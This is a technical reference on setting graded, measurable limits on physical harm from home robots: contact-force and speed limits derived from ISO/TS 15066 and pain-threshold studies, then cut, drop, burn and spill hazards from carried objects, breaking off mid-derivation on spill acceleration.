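# Graded Limits on Physical Harm for Home Robots That Work Alongside People

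## What home robots can do to people, and what a graded requirement is

Home robots are machines that move around or do physical work in the places where people live. They range from disc-shaped vacuum cleaners weighing a few kilograms to humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, that can carry a full laundry basket. A vacuum cleaner can trip someone. A robot with arms can also bump, pinch, cut or scald a person, or knock them over. The results range from brief annoyance to a broken hip. A graded requirement is a safety requirement that is stricter the more severe the harm it guards against. For example, it may allow a robot to brush against a sleeve now and then, but require its maker to show with great confidence that the robot will not pour boiling water on a child. Most of the difficulty is in making the requirement measurable, so that a laboratory can tell whether a particular robot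 meets it.

### How far robots have reached homes

Most home robots are still household appliances. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports sales of close to 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024. Of these, 97% were for domestic tasks, a class that includes vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Registered sales of robots for care at home, which would touch people the most, totaled 536. Consumer sales rose another 37% in 2025, according to the federation's press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

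Humanoid robot shipments are growing quickly, but most of the robots go to places other than homes. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, with shops, theme parks and public venues driving the growth (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year gives over 60% to entertainment, education and data collection, about 19% to guiding and retail, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics (杨, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, 2026). That leaves roughly 3% at most for everything else, including homes. The totals are uncertain. Counterpoint puts worldwide shipments for that half-year at about 22,000, while a Chinese industry report cited by 吴 (2026), in *人形机器人出货量激增却难进家门*, puts China's alone at over 40,000.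 But figures for 2025 from the research firm IDC, which 吴 also cites, also show household service as a very small share.

The first general-purpose robots for private homes are on order or in trials. The best known is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives its height as 5 feet 5 inches (165 cm), its weight as just under 66 pounds (30 kg), the maker's rated lifting capacity as 154 pounds (70 kg), and its price as at least $20,000, or around $500 a month to rent. 1X takes pre-orders and has promised to ship the first units to homes in 2026. It aims to build 10,000 in its California factory's first year and will test the early units internally before sending any to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. When NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, The Robot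 Report notes. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners at $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

How well such machines cope with a home is harder to establish than the headlines suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares a 12% success rate on household tasks with 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of robot manipulation. News reports have repeated the 12% as a result from real homes, but eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to the top team's 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities that also runs in simulation. The comparison, which is between short manipulation tasks and long household ones, does show that robots often fail partway through a chore. A robot that stops there may be standing in a hallway holding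 a full saucepan.

Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years, according to *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026). The chairman of the appliance maker Ecovacs told a 2026 conference that humanoid robots would enter homes in three years by an optimistic estimate and five by a pessimistic one.

### Motions that nobody writes down

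An engineer programs a conventional industrial arm with a sequence of positions and speeds, and can check it step by step before the arm moves. General-purpose home robots increasingly run on a learned policy instead, which is a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into motions. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned policy whose inputs are camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "bring Grandma her tea".

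*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts common to modern VLA models. A visual encoder turns camera images into lists of numbers that represent what is in view. A large language model, called the language backbone, combines these numbers with the instruction and often with the robot's joint positions. An action decoder then converts the result into motor commands. Many systems produce a short run of future actions from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother and reduces how often the model replans. If a child steps forward during the run, the remaining actions are still based on an image taken before the child moved, so something else has to detect the child.

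Training has two main stages. Developers first train the encoder and the backbone on images and text from the internet, and then tune the whole model on recorded demonstrations, many of them from people steering a robot by remote control. One widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. In this second stage the training procedure usually minimises

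L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

Here π_θ is the policy with adjustable parameters θ, aₜ is the action that the demonstrator took at time t, o≤ₜ stands for all observations up to then, and l is the instruction. E denotes the average over the demonstrations. Lowering L makes the demonstrator's actions more probable. The formula has no term for contact force, liquid temperature or distance to a person. A policy trained this way is gentle to the extent that its demonstrators were gentle and the present scene resembles theirs. Nobody can work out its future motions from its parameters, so an inspector has to approve a set of limits that every motion must stay within, rather than each motion individually.

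### The factory and the home

About 5 million industrial robots work in factories, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and most experience with robot safety comes from those factories. The people near such a robot are typically adults whose employer has trained them. The robot repeats a known task, and a fence or a painted line shows where it can reach.

Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that any claim of safety should specify the intended users, the task, the environment, the kinds of contact allowed and any assumed training or protective equipment. A factory engineer can specify these easily, but in a home almost all of them are uncertain. The robot may encounter a neighbour who has never seen it, a two-year-old or a dog, and nobody wears safety shoes. Its task may change from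 doing laundry to making lunch, and 吴 lists slippery floors, loose pets and toys underfoot among the ordinary reasons robots struggle in homes.

Objects add dangers that a collision check often misses. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can follow a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. The paper also points out that abandoning a task does not return the room to its earlier state. If the robot stops an errand while holding a filled container, it still has to put the container down safely.

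### Harm, risk and the six grades

In machinery safety, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot liquid or a robot's moving elbow. Harm means physical injury or damage to health. Severity is how bad the harm would be, probability is how likely it is to occur, and risk combines the two. A robot that bruises somebody every month and one that breaks somebody's hip once in fifty years pose different risks, and an engineer would need to consider both severity and probability to decide which to fix first.

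The probability of a mistake matters because robots move so often. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those would hurt nobody. Whether 100 mistakes a day is tolerable depends on how many injure someone, which an overall reliability figure doesn't measure.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) is a medical scale that ranks injuries by severity from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and crash researchers use it to compare injuries. Much of what a household robot might do to people is less severe than a minor injury, so the harm grades in the following table add three levels below AIS 1. These grades are illustrative and were made for this reference. Regulators and doctors do not use them.

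| Harm grade | Effect on the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | An arm brushes a loose sleeve |
| 1 | Discomfort | A steady push that makes someone step aside |
| 2 | Pain without injury | A pinch that hurts and leaves no mark |
| 3 | Minor injury (AIS 1) | A bruise or a shallow cut |
| 4 | Moderate injury (AIS 2) | A simple fracture of the wrist |
| 5 | Serious injury or worse (AIS 3+) | A broken hip |

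The grades rank harm by severity, but the numbers don't measure how much worse one grade is than another, so grade 4 is not twice as bad as grade 2. The same type of accident can receive different grades. A scald can be minor or serious depending on its depth and how much skin it covers, and a nudge that makes a teenager step aside can knock a frail person to the floor. The line between grades 1 and 2 is the point at which pressure begins to hurt, which researchers have measured on volunteers.

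Let p_g be the probability, per hour of operation, that the robot causes harm of grade g or worse, and let P_g be the highest value the specification allows. The graded requirement is p_g ≤ P_g for every grade from 1 to 5, with P₁ > P₂ > P₃ > P₄ > P₅.

Nobody can test the upper grades directly, because the test would take too long and a failure would mean that somebody was badly hurt. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in N hours, a tester needs about 3N hours without an occurrence. A ceiling of one serious injury per million hours would therefore require about three million hours without one, or about 340 years for one robot running continuously. Engineers instead translate the ceilings into limits on quantities they can measure in an afternoon with a dummy or an instrument, such as the force of a contact, the temperature of a drink, or the robot's speed at a given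 distance from a person.

### One rule for every touch

A robot is carrying a mug of hot tea through a narrow kitchen. A toddler is sitting on the floor beside its path, and the grandmother who asked for the tea is standing at the far counter with one hand on it for balance. The robot has little room to pass either of them. Its arm could bump the grandmother, its base could run into the child, and the tea could spill on both of them even if the robot touches neither.

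The instruction "Never touch a person" would stop this robot from doing its job, since handing over a mug brings its hand and the person's together, and helping someone out of a chair or into a coat requires contact throughout. Pagliarani and colleagues note that robots which rely on avoidance alone may halt or withdraw so often that people can't work with them. In the narrow kitchen, the robot would stop short of the toddler and stay there, holding the tea above the child.

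The same rule is too weak in another respect. It covers touching but not spills, so a robot that spills the tea while swerving to avoid the grandmother's cardigan has followed it. Under the rule, a brushed sleeve and a crushed finger are also the same violation, so a developer who trains or tests a policy against it has no reason to prefer the first to the second.

There is still a good case for plain yes-or-no limits. A laboratory can measure one number, pass or fail the machine, and expect a second laboratory to get the same result. A manufacturer cannot argue that faster service justifies a rare burn. Simple limits are also quicker to agree on, which matters because safety standards lag behind the technology. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reports this lag in a review of 121 studies. Most importantly, a single limit works without the robot having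 to recognise who is in front of it. Graded limits often depend on that recognition, and a robot that mistakes a toddler for a large doll will enforce the wrong limit. Tsai and colleagues discuss CORE, a navigation method that infers rules from camera images and then enforces them. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, its remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce correct boundaries.

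A graded requirement also ends in yes-or-no tests, which weakens the objection about testing. Once the person, the body part and the object are fixed, there is one limit to check. For contact force, Pagliarani and colleagues define a margin ρ = 1 − F/F_max, where F is the measured force and F_max is the limit for that context. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 100 newtons. A contact of 80 newtons gives a margin of +0.2 and passes, and one of 120 newtons gives −0.2 and fails. The certifier can use the sign to pass or fail the robot, and the developer can use the size to see how close the robot came to the limit. Grading does require more tests, however. Three kinds of occupant, five kinds of held object and four regions of the body make sixty cases.

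The objection about recognition is the more serious of the two, and no choice of scale removes it. A specification can reduce the problem by making the strictest limit the default. The robot then treats anyone it has not identified as the most fragile person who might be there, and relaxes the limit only on good evidence, though this makes it slower. Flat prohibitions still belong at the top of the scale, because a robot should not weigh a serious scald against serving tea late.

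## Contact force: from pain thresholds to speed limits

To use a margin such as ρ = 1 − F/F_max, an engineer needs a value of F_max for each part of the body and the speed at which the robot can move without exceeding it. The usual source for both is ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of an adult's body. ISO intended these limits to keep unplanned contacts below the pain-onset threshold, the force or pressure at which a feeling of pressure first becomes painful. ISO carried the limits over unchanged into its 2025 standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). It is now revising the specification as ISO 15066-1.

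The limits also depend on the kind of contact. Transient contact is a brief impact, shorter than half a second, that the body part can recoil from. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressing, such as a gripper trapping a hand against a table. ISO allows twice as much force in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the limit is the same for both.

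### Two masses and a spring

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a simplified model of a collision along a straight line. They treat the robot as a block of mass m_R, its effective mass, which is the mass it presents at the contact point in the direction of impact. The body part it hits is a second block, of mass m_H, and the skin, fat and muscle are a spring of stiffness k between the two.

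Suppose that the person is standing still and the robot arrives at speed v. (If the person is moving, v is the relative speed.) Just before contact, the kinetic energy is ½m_R v². The spring then shortens, slowing the robot and pushing the body part away, until both move at the same speed v*. Total momentum stays constant, so

m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

At that instant the tissue is at its most compressed and the force on it is at its peak. The two blocks moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot brought, and the spring holds the difference:

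ΔK = ½m_R v² − ½(m_R + m_H)v*² = ½v² / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting F to the limit F_max, and the two energies equal, gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The same speed limit follows from the maximum energy the tissue may absorb, U_max = F_max²/2k, which gives v_max = √[2U_max(1/m_R + 1/m_H)]. The last form of this equation printed by Zanella and colleagues omits the 2 and leaves U_max outside the square root, so it gives the wrong speed.

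The permitted speed rises in proportion to the force limit, and falls if the tissue is stiffer or either mass is larger. Whether the robot bounces off afterwards does not affect this speed, because the force has already peaked. The model leaves out the motors. A robot that keeps driving forward after contact adds force that the speed limit does not control, so it also needs a limit on how hard it can push.

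### The robot's effective mass

An arm that weighs 10 kg does not hit like a 10 kg block, because the parts near its base hardly move. ISO's estimate allows for this by counting half of the moving mass:

m_R = m_total/2 + m_L

Here m_total is the mass of all the moving parts and m_L is the payload, including the gripper and whatever it holds. A more exact method, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) set beside ISO's in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, takes account of the arm's posture q and the direction of impact u:

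m_R = [uᵀ J(q) M(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ u]⁻¹

The Jacobian matrix J(q) converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and the inertia matrix M(q) relates joint torques to the accelerations they cause. Read from right to left, the expression in brackets describes the effect of a push on the arm. A push of one newton in direction u creates torques at the joints, which accelerate the joints and therefore the contact point. The result is acceleration per newton, and its inverse is the effective mass. When an arm is stretched straight out, a sideways push on its hand swings it easily, but a push along the arm towards the shoulder doesn't bend any joint, so the effective mass in that direction is far larger.

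Zanella and colleagues compared the two estimates on a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, across a grid of hand positions and 20 directions of impact. ISO's estimate was 5.5 kg without a gripper. Using it cut the average permitted speed by 43% for contact with the abdomen but only 10% for contact with a hand, where the hand's own small mass matters more. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, also find that ISO's estimate is too high in most cases. But in postures where the true effective mass is above the estimate, such as a straight-armed reach towards somebody, the estimate allows the robot to move dangerously fast.

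Software can also reduce the effective mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi simulated a controller that makes a robot arm yield to contact as if it were lighter, which raised the permitted speed. But the motors have to respond before the force peaks. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) swung a pendulum into volunteers' arms and thighs and found that the force peaked, on average, 28 to 41 milliseconds after first contact.

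### A chest and a trapped hand

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce ISO's values for 12 regions of the body. For the chest they are a quasi-static limit of 140 newtons (N), a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. Doubling the force for a transient contact gives 280 N. If the robot's effective mass is 5 kg, then

v_max = 280/√25,000 × √(1/5 + 1/40) = 1.77 × 0.474 ≈ 0.84 m/s

That is a slow walking pace. At the limit, the chest wall gives way by about 11 mm and stores 1.6 joules.

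When the robot carries 5 kg of laundry in its gripper, its effective mass is 10 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.63 m/s. ISO's half-mass rule suits an arm on a fixed base, but a 30 kg humanoid that walks into someone can bring nearly all of its mass to the collision. The same formula then gives a limit of 0.43 m/s.

Now suppose that somebody is resting a hand on the worktop when the robot lowers its gripper onto it. ISO's values for the hand are 140 N, 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg. The hand can't recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the term 1/m_H disappears:

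v_max = 140/√75,000 × √(1/5) = 0.511 × 0.447 ≈ 0.23 m/s

If the same hand were in mid-air, the speed limit would be 1.40 m/s, six times as high, because the hand could recoil and the doubled force limit would apply.

This is stricter than ISO's own method. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but keeps the finite mass in the formula, as though the trapped hand could still move away. For the robot above, that gives a speed limit of 0.70 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 430 N on a trapped hand, three times the limit. Homes have many worktops, drawers and door frames that can trap a hand, so a home specification should use the infinite mass wherever clamping is possible.

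Even 0.23 m/s is too fast if the robot might hit a face. ISO's limit for the face is 65 N, with no increase for impacts, and the permitted speed for a 5 kg effective mass is 0.16 m/s. A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it may hit has to be limited to the speed that is safe for the face. For the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues put this default speed at 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. They calculate that an arm able to recognise a free-moving trunk or limb could safely move more than ten times as fast.

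### Where the force limits come from

The best-known measurements of pain thresholds come from the University of Mainz, which tested about 100 adults at 29 points on the body for DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organization. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. The researchers held each volunteer still and pressed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against the skin, increasing the force by 2 to 5 N every second. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The study produced about 9,000 usable measurements.

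It is less clear how much of ISO's table rests on them. DGUV credits the study with both force and pressure limits. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, trace only the pressure limits for clamping to Mainz. They describe the limits for blunt contact and for impacts as provisional values that ISO took from a literature survey, for use until better data arrived. Han and colleagues (2024) add that some of that literature concerned the onset of injury rather than pain. The 280 N limit in the chest example is for a blunt impact, so it is provisional.

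To supply the missing data, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 adults across 28 body sites. They left out the neck muscle because their physicians judged that a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. For pressing, they used an algometer, which pushed a probe into the skin at 1 mm per second and recorded the force. For impacts, they used a pendulum of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg and raised its speed in steps, usually of 0.05 m/s, until the volunteer reported pain. They took the midpoint between the last two blows as the threshold. Their blunt probe was a foam disc 30 mm across. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

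Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 body sites of 40 healthy men in their twenties and recorded the force at which pain began and the force at which the men could bear no more. The table compares the results for eight sites with ISO's limits, all in newtons. Each ISO limit is for the surrounding region, such as the face for the jaw muscle.

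| Site | ISO, pressing | ISO, impact | Behrens and colleagues, pressing | Behrens and colleagues, impact | Han and colleagues, pain onset | Han and colleagues, maximum bearable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 | 110 | 150 | 111 | 413 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 65 | 40 | 70 | 36 | 110 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 420 | 60 | 100 | 45 | 255 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 280 | 80 | 110 | 50 | 246 |
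| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 60 | 90 | 37 | 149 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 280 | 150 | 250 | 96 | 460 |
| Thigh | 220 | 440 | 140 | 200 | 87 | 261 |
| Shin | 130 | 260 | 150 | 260 | 94 | 384 |

ISO's limits for the trunk are well above the forces at which volunteers reported pain. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 110 N for an impact on the breastbone, which lowers the speed limit in the chest example from 0.84 to 0.33 m/s. Their figures for the hand and shin are much closer to ISO's.

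The measured values in the table are 75th percentiles, following the convention behind ISO's pressure limits. Three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower force, so a robot that exactly meets such a limit will slightly hurt most of the people it touches with the full permitted force.

Pain limits also depend on the mix of men and women in the group. Behrens and colleagues found a difference between the sexes at more than half of their sites. Their fitted model puts the median threshold for pressing on the breastbone at about 37 N for women and 70 N for men. Their proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male. For a group of women, the same model gives a 75th percentile of about 51 N at the breastbone, compared with 80 N in the table. People writing a specification for home robots have no reason to assume a mostly male household, and none of these studies tested children or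 people past working age.

### Impacts, edges and long contacts

ISO sets the force limit for impacts at twice the limit for pressing, which is a reasonable average, but the right ratio varies widely across the body. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues found that volunteers tolerated 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in pressing, averaged over all sites. The ratio was only about 1.4 at the breastbone, but 2.6 at the fingertip. Doubling the limit therefore allows too much force on the chest and too little on the fingers. Measuring limits for impacts directly would make the factor unnecessary.

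Contact area decides whether force or pressure is the tighter limit. In their report *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe a permitted force that rises with contact area and then levels off. For a small contact area A, the permitted force is p_max × A, where p_max is the pressure limit, and it stops rising when it reaches the force limit, F_max. ISO's limits for the breastbone are 120 N/cm² and 140 N, so the changeover comes at about 1.2 cm², roughly the size of a fingertip. Under this rule, Zanella and colleagues' claim that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed holds only below the changeover. So padding a robot's knuckle helps a great deal, but widening an already broad forearm does not raise the limit. Points, blades and hot surfaces need separate limits because they injure in other ways.

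The pressure limits are also in doubt. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz tests on 11 people with the same type of device and could not reproduce the pressures. Their limit for the abdomen, for example, is 40 N/cm², compared with ISO's 140. The forces in the two studies agreed much better, which suggests that the discrepancy comes from how one of the teams measured or processed pressure. Behrens and colleagues question the Mainz values because the Mainz team reported a high-percentile threshold of 335 N/cm² at the abdomen but a force of only 36 N, although the soft belly should have spread the load over at least 1 cm² of the plunger. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 90 Korean men that are also much closer to Behrens and Pliske's than to the Mainz values. Behrens and Pliske recommend replacing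 the Mainz limits in future standards, and a home specification should use the lower values until the disagreement is settled.

The shape of the contact surface matters even when it is fairly blunt. In their 2024 tests, Han and colleagues struck 37 men with a metal cylinder of 40 mm radius and with a wedge whose edge had a radius of 5 mm. The 75th percentile for the upper arm was 272 N with the cylinder and 168 N with the wedge. Behrens and colleagues had proposed 110 N for the same muscle, but they strapped their volunteers' limbs in place, while the men in Han's tests could move with the blow. The two studies also used different probes and a different mix of men and women. A single force limit for each body region cannot account for these differences. A manufacturer that relies on a higher limit should have to show that its robot's surfaces match the conditions of the test that produced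 the limit.

Long contacts are the largest gap. The formula describes a collision that peaks within a fraction of a second, but a robot that helps someone out of a chair may press on their back for half a minute, several times a day. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards barely cover the strain that prolonged or repeated loading can cause.

### Energy as an alternative

Since the speed limit comes from an energy balance, an engineer can limit energy directly. Benzi and colleagues do this with an energy tank, a variable in the control software that tracks how much more energy the motors may put into the arm. The allowed energy can depend on which part of the person's body is closest to the robot.

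Designers need to distinguish the robot's kinetic energy from the energy the tissue absorbs. In the chest example, the robot has 1.76 joules at impact, of which the tissue absorbs 1.57 and the rest remains as motion. Some controllers cap the robot's kinetic energy at what the tissue can absorb. Zanella and colleagues explain that this treats every contact as a clamped one. The cap makes little difference for the chest, but for a hand in mid-air it lowers the speed limit from 1.40 to 0.46 m/s.

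Energy is a poor measure of pain. Zanella and colleagues note that a needle can cause sharp pain at the same energy at which a foam ball causes little or none. How quickly the energy arrives also matters, so some controllers limit power as well. In a 2022 study, Han and colleagues compared force, pressure and energy per unit area, and favoured force and pressure because volunteers' results varied less on those two measures. This is weak evidence, since the standard deviations they compared were in different units.

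### From pain to injury

Pain onset marks the step from grade 1, discomfort, to grade 2, pain without injury. A limit at the 75th percentile keeps only a quarter of people within grade 1. To protect nearly everyone from pain, the limit has to be much lower. For a fingertip under a blunt probe, the model that Behrens and colleagues fitted gives

F_q = 100 N × [q/(1 − q)]^0.37

where q is the share of people who feel pain at or below the force F_q. Three quarters do so at about 150 N, and one in twenty at about 34 N. With 34 N as the limit for the trapped hand, the permitted speed falls from 0.23 to 0.06 m/s. This estimate rests on 41 people, so the low end is uncertain, but it shows how much slowness a strict grade 1 limit would cost. A specification could reasonably permit occasional grade 2 contacts and save its strictest demands for injuries.

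There is good evidence that contact at pain onset does not injure healthy adults. Park and colleagues photographed the skin after each of 4,050 tests. They found dents and redness in many cases and scratches in four, but nobody reported damage that lasted until the next day. Behrens and colleagues saw no injuries. Han and colleagues tested 40 men up to the maximum pain they could bear. Very few had even minor bruising, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. For these men, grade 2 at the breastbone ranged from about 50 N to at least 246 N.

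The force at which grade 3 begins is much less certain. Park and colleagues explain that ISO used pain thresholds partly because accurate data on mild injuries do not exist and injuring volunteers to obtain them is hard to justify. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain begins, but they knew of only one pilot study that had tested this on several people. Their group has since published a model of blunt injuries to the hand and arm, but it does not cover the head or trunk.

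If the factor of three holds for the shoulder joint, bruising from an impact would begin at around 300 N, below the 420 N that ISO permits there. At the breastbone, it would begin at around 330 N, above ISO's limit of 280 N. These figures are rough, since the men in the 2022 Korean study often withstood more than three times their onset force without a bruise, although the soft rubber probe may have helped prevent bruising. Still, some limits in the ISO table may not keep a contact below grade 3.

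For grades 4 and 5, researchers have mostly measured energy. Zanella and colleagues review experiments in which researchers loaded pieces of skull and neck from dead bodies, including infant skulls, until the pieces broke, and calculated the energy absorbed. Other researchers have related the risk of concussion to the power of a head impact. These thresholds vary less from person to person than pain does, because a fracture does not depend on anybody's judgement. But they come from cadavers, crash dummies and accident reconstructions, and provide little information about bruises or swelling in living people. They also describe damage only at the point of contact, and a push well below every force limit can still break a hip if the person falls.

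## Hazards of the objects a robot holds or moves

Under ISO's force limits, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg may hit a hand in mid-air at up to 1.40 m/s. The calculation behind that speed assumes a blunt contact surface. If the gripper is holding a metal baking tray, the rim hits first and may cut the hand. If it is holding a mug of hot tea, the tea may cause a burn even if the bump is harmless. An object can raise the same motion from grade 1 or 2 to grade 4 or 5, so a specification has to cover what the robot carries as well as how hard its body hits.

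### Sharp edges

A thin edge concentrates force on a small area of skin. At the breastbone, ISO's pressure limit of 120 N/cm² allows about 38 N through a strip 1.6 mm wide and 20 mm long, compared with 140 N through a broad surface. But these limits concern pain and are a poor guide to how much force would cut the skin.

In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) looked for the energy at which cuts begin. They used pigs' front paws in place of human hands, and the dew claws (small toes at the back of the foot) in place of fingers. One pendulum carried the paw and could swing back as an arm would, with a mass of about 2.6 kg to represent a hand and forearm or 6.4 kg to represent a whole arm. Another pendulum represented the robot, with an effective mass of about 1.4 to 9.5 kg and a speed of 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 m/s. It carried one of three aluminium impactors: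 a 90° wedge, an unfinished 90° edge, or a sheet 1.6 mm thick. The impactor struck at 45° or 70° and then slid along the skin, which engineers call a shearing contact.

The 1,080 collisions produced 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. Another 409 left imprints in the skin, which the team did not count as injuries. The injury rate was 11% at 45° and 19% at 70°. Abrasions slightly outnumbered cuts at 45°, but at 70° there were four times as many cuts as abrasions. Kirschner and colleagues compared these results with their group's earlier tests of perpendicular hits. They found that when a paw was free to recoil, it took more than twice as much energy to injure it with a shearing contact as with a perpendicular hit. So a robot that passes a test with shearing contacts could still cut someone in a perpendicular hit.

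The table gives the energies at which cuts or abrasions began in shearing contacts with the heavier arm. The other columns convert each energy into the speed of a 5 kg robot and the drop height of a 500 g object.

| Impactor | Energy | Speed, 5 kg robot | Drop height, 500 g object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° wedge | 2.68 J | 1.04 m/s | 55 cm |
| 1.6 mm sheet | 1.10 J | 0.66 m/s | 22 cm |
| 90° edge | 0.78 J | 0.56 m/s | 16 cm |

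For a perpendicular hit, the energies and drop heights would be less than half of these, and the speeds at least 30% lower. At 1.40 m/s, the 5 kg robot has 4.9 J of kinetic energy, six times the figure for the edge. The lowest energy that caused a tendon injury in the tests was 2.87 J. On the harm scale, a shallow cut is grade 3 and a tendon injury is roughly grade 4.

Even these limits may be too high. The lightest and slowest hits with the edge had about 0.7 J, so the tests could not show how far below 0.78 J cuts begin. Kirschner and colleagues also set their thresholds at the 5th percentile of the energies that caused injury, so some injuries occurred at lower energies, and they expect human skin to be no tougher than a pig's. A sharpened kitchen knife is also far sharper than a square aluminium edge. The database can help set limits for a robot carrying trays or metal boxes, but a knife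 needs its own rules, such as keeping it in a sheath or always pointing the blade away from people.

### Weight and drop height

An object of mass m that falls from height h arrives with energy E = mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s². A full one-litre bottle that slips from a gripper one metre above someone's foot lands at 4.4 m/s with 9.8 J. If a specification sets an energy limit E_max, the greatest permitted height above a person is

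h_max = E_max / (mg)

Experiments on cuts from falling objects cover much shorter drops. In an earlier study that Kirschner and colleagues include in their database, weights of 0.5 to 8 kg hit paws that could not recoil at 0.20 to 2.0 m/s, the speeds an object reaches after falling 2 mm to 20 cm. The database also has no thresholds for the head or the foot, where a dropped object is more likely to land.

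A height limit is not enough on its own, because a robot can't carry shopping 16 cm above the floor. A more practical requirement is that the robot must not move an object over any part of a person if dropping it from that height would exceed the energy limit. The requirement can also include a minimum grip strength, which a tester can check by pulling on the held object with a force of, for example, twice its weight.

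### Heat

Burns depend on how hot the skin gets and for how long. In the 1940s, Moritz and Henriques heated the skin of pigs and human volunteers and found that it burned after about six hours at 44°C and after about five seconds at 60°C. ISO 13732-1, the standard on burns from hot surfaces, sets thresholds by material and contact time. For one minute of contact, the thresholds are 51°C for bare metal, 56°C for glass and ceramics, and 60°C for plastic and wood. For ten minutes, the threshold is 48°C for all these materials.

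The thresholds differ because metal quickly replaces the heat that the skin draws from its surface. When skin at temperature T_s touches a thick object at temperature T_o, the surface between them soon settles near

T = (e_s T_s + e_o T_o) / (e_s + e_o)

Here e is thermal effusivity, a measure of how readily a material gives up or absorbs heat. In standard units it is about 1,200 for skin, 8,000 for stainless steel and 400 for wood. If the skin is at 33°C, touching a steel pan at 70°C brings the skin's surface to about 65°C, while touching a wooden spoon at the same temperature brings it to about 42°C. The robot therefore needs information about an object's material as well as its temperature.

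People who touch a hot pan usually pull away within a second, but they can't if the robot has trapped their hand against it, so the stricter thresholds for long contact should apply wherever clamping is possible. A temperature sensor in the gripper can measure an object's temperature before a handover. An infrared camera works from further away, but it reads too low on shiny metal.

### Spills

Spilled tea soaks into clothing and stays against the skin, so the person cannot end the contact by pulling away. The severity of the burn depends on the tea's temperature and how much skin it covers. The tea in a 250 ml mug can cover 2,500 cm², about the area of four A4 sheets, to a depth of 1 mm. Temperature and volume are both easy to limit, and a lid reduces how much can spill.

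The robot can also limit tilt and acceleration. In a mug of inner radius r, filled to a distance c below the rim, still liquid reaches the rim when the mug tilts by an angle θ with tan θ = c/r. Steady acceleration a makes the surface slope in the same way, with a slope of a/g, which gives

a_max = gc/r

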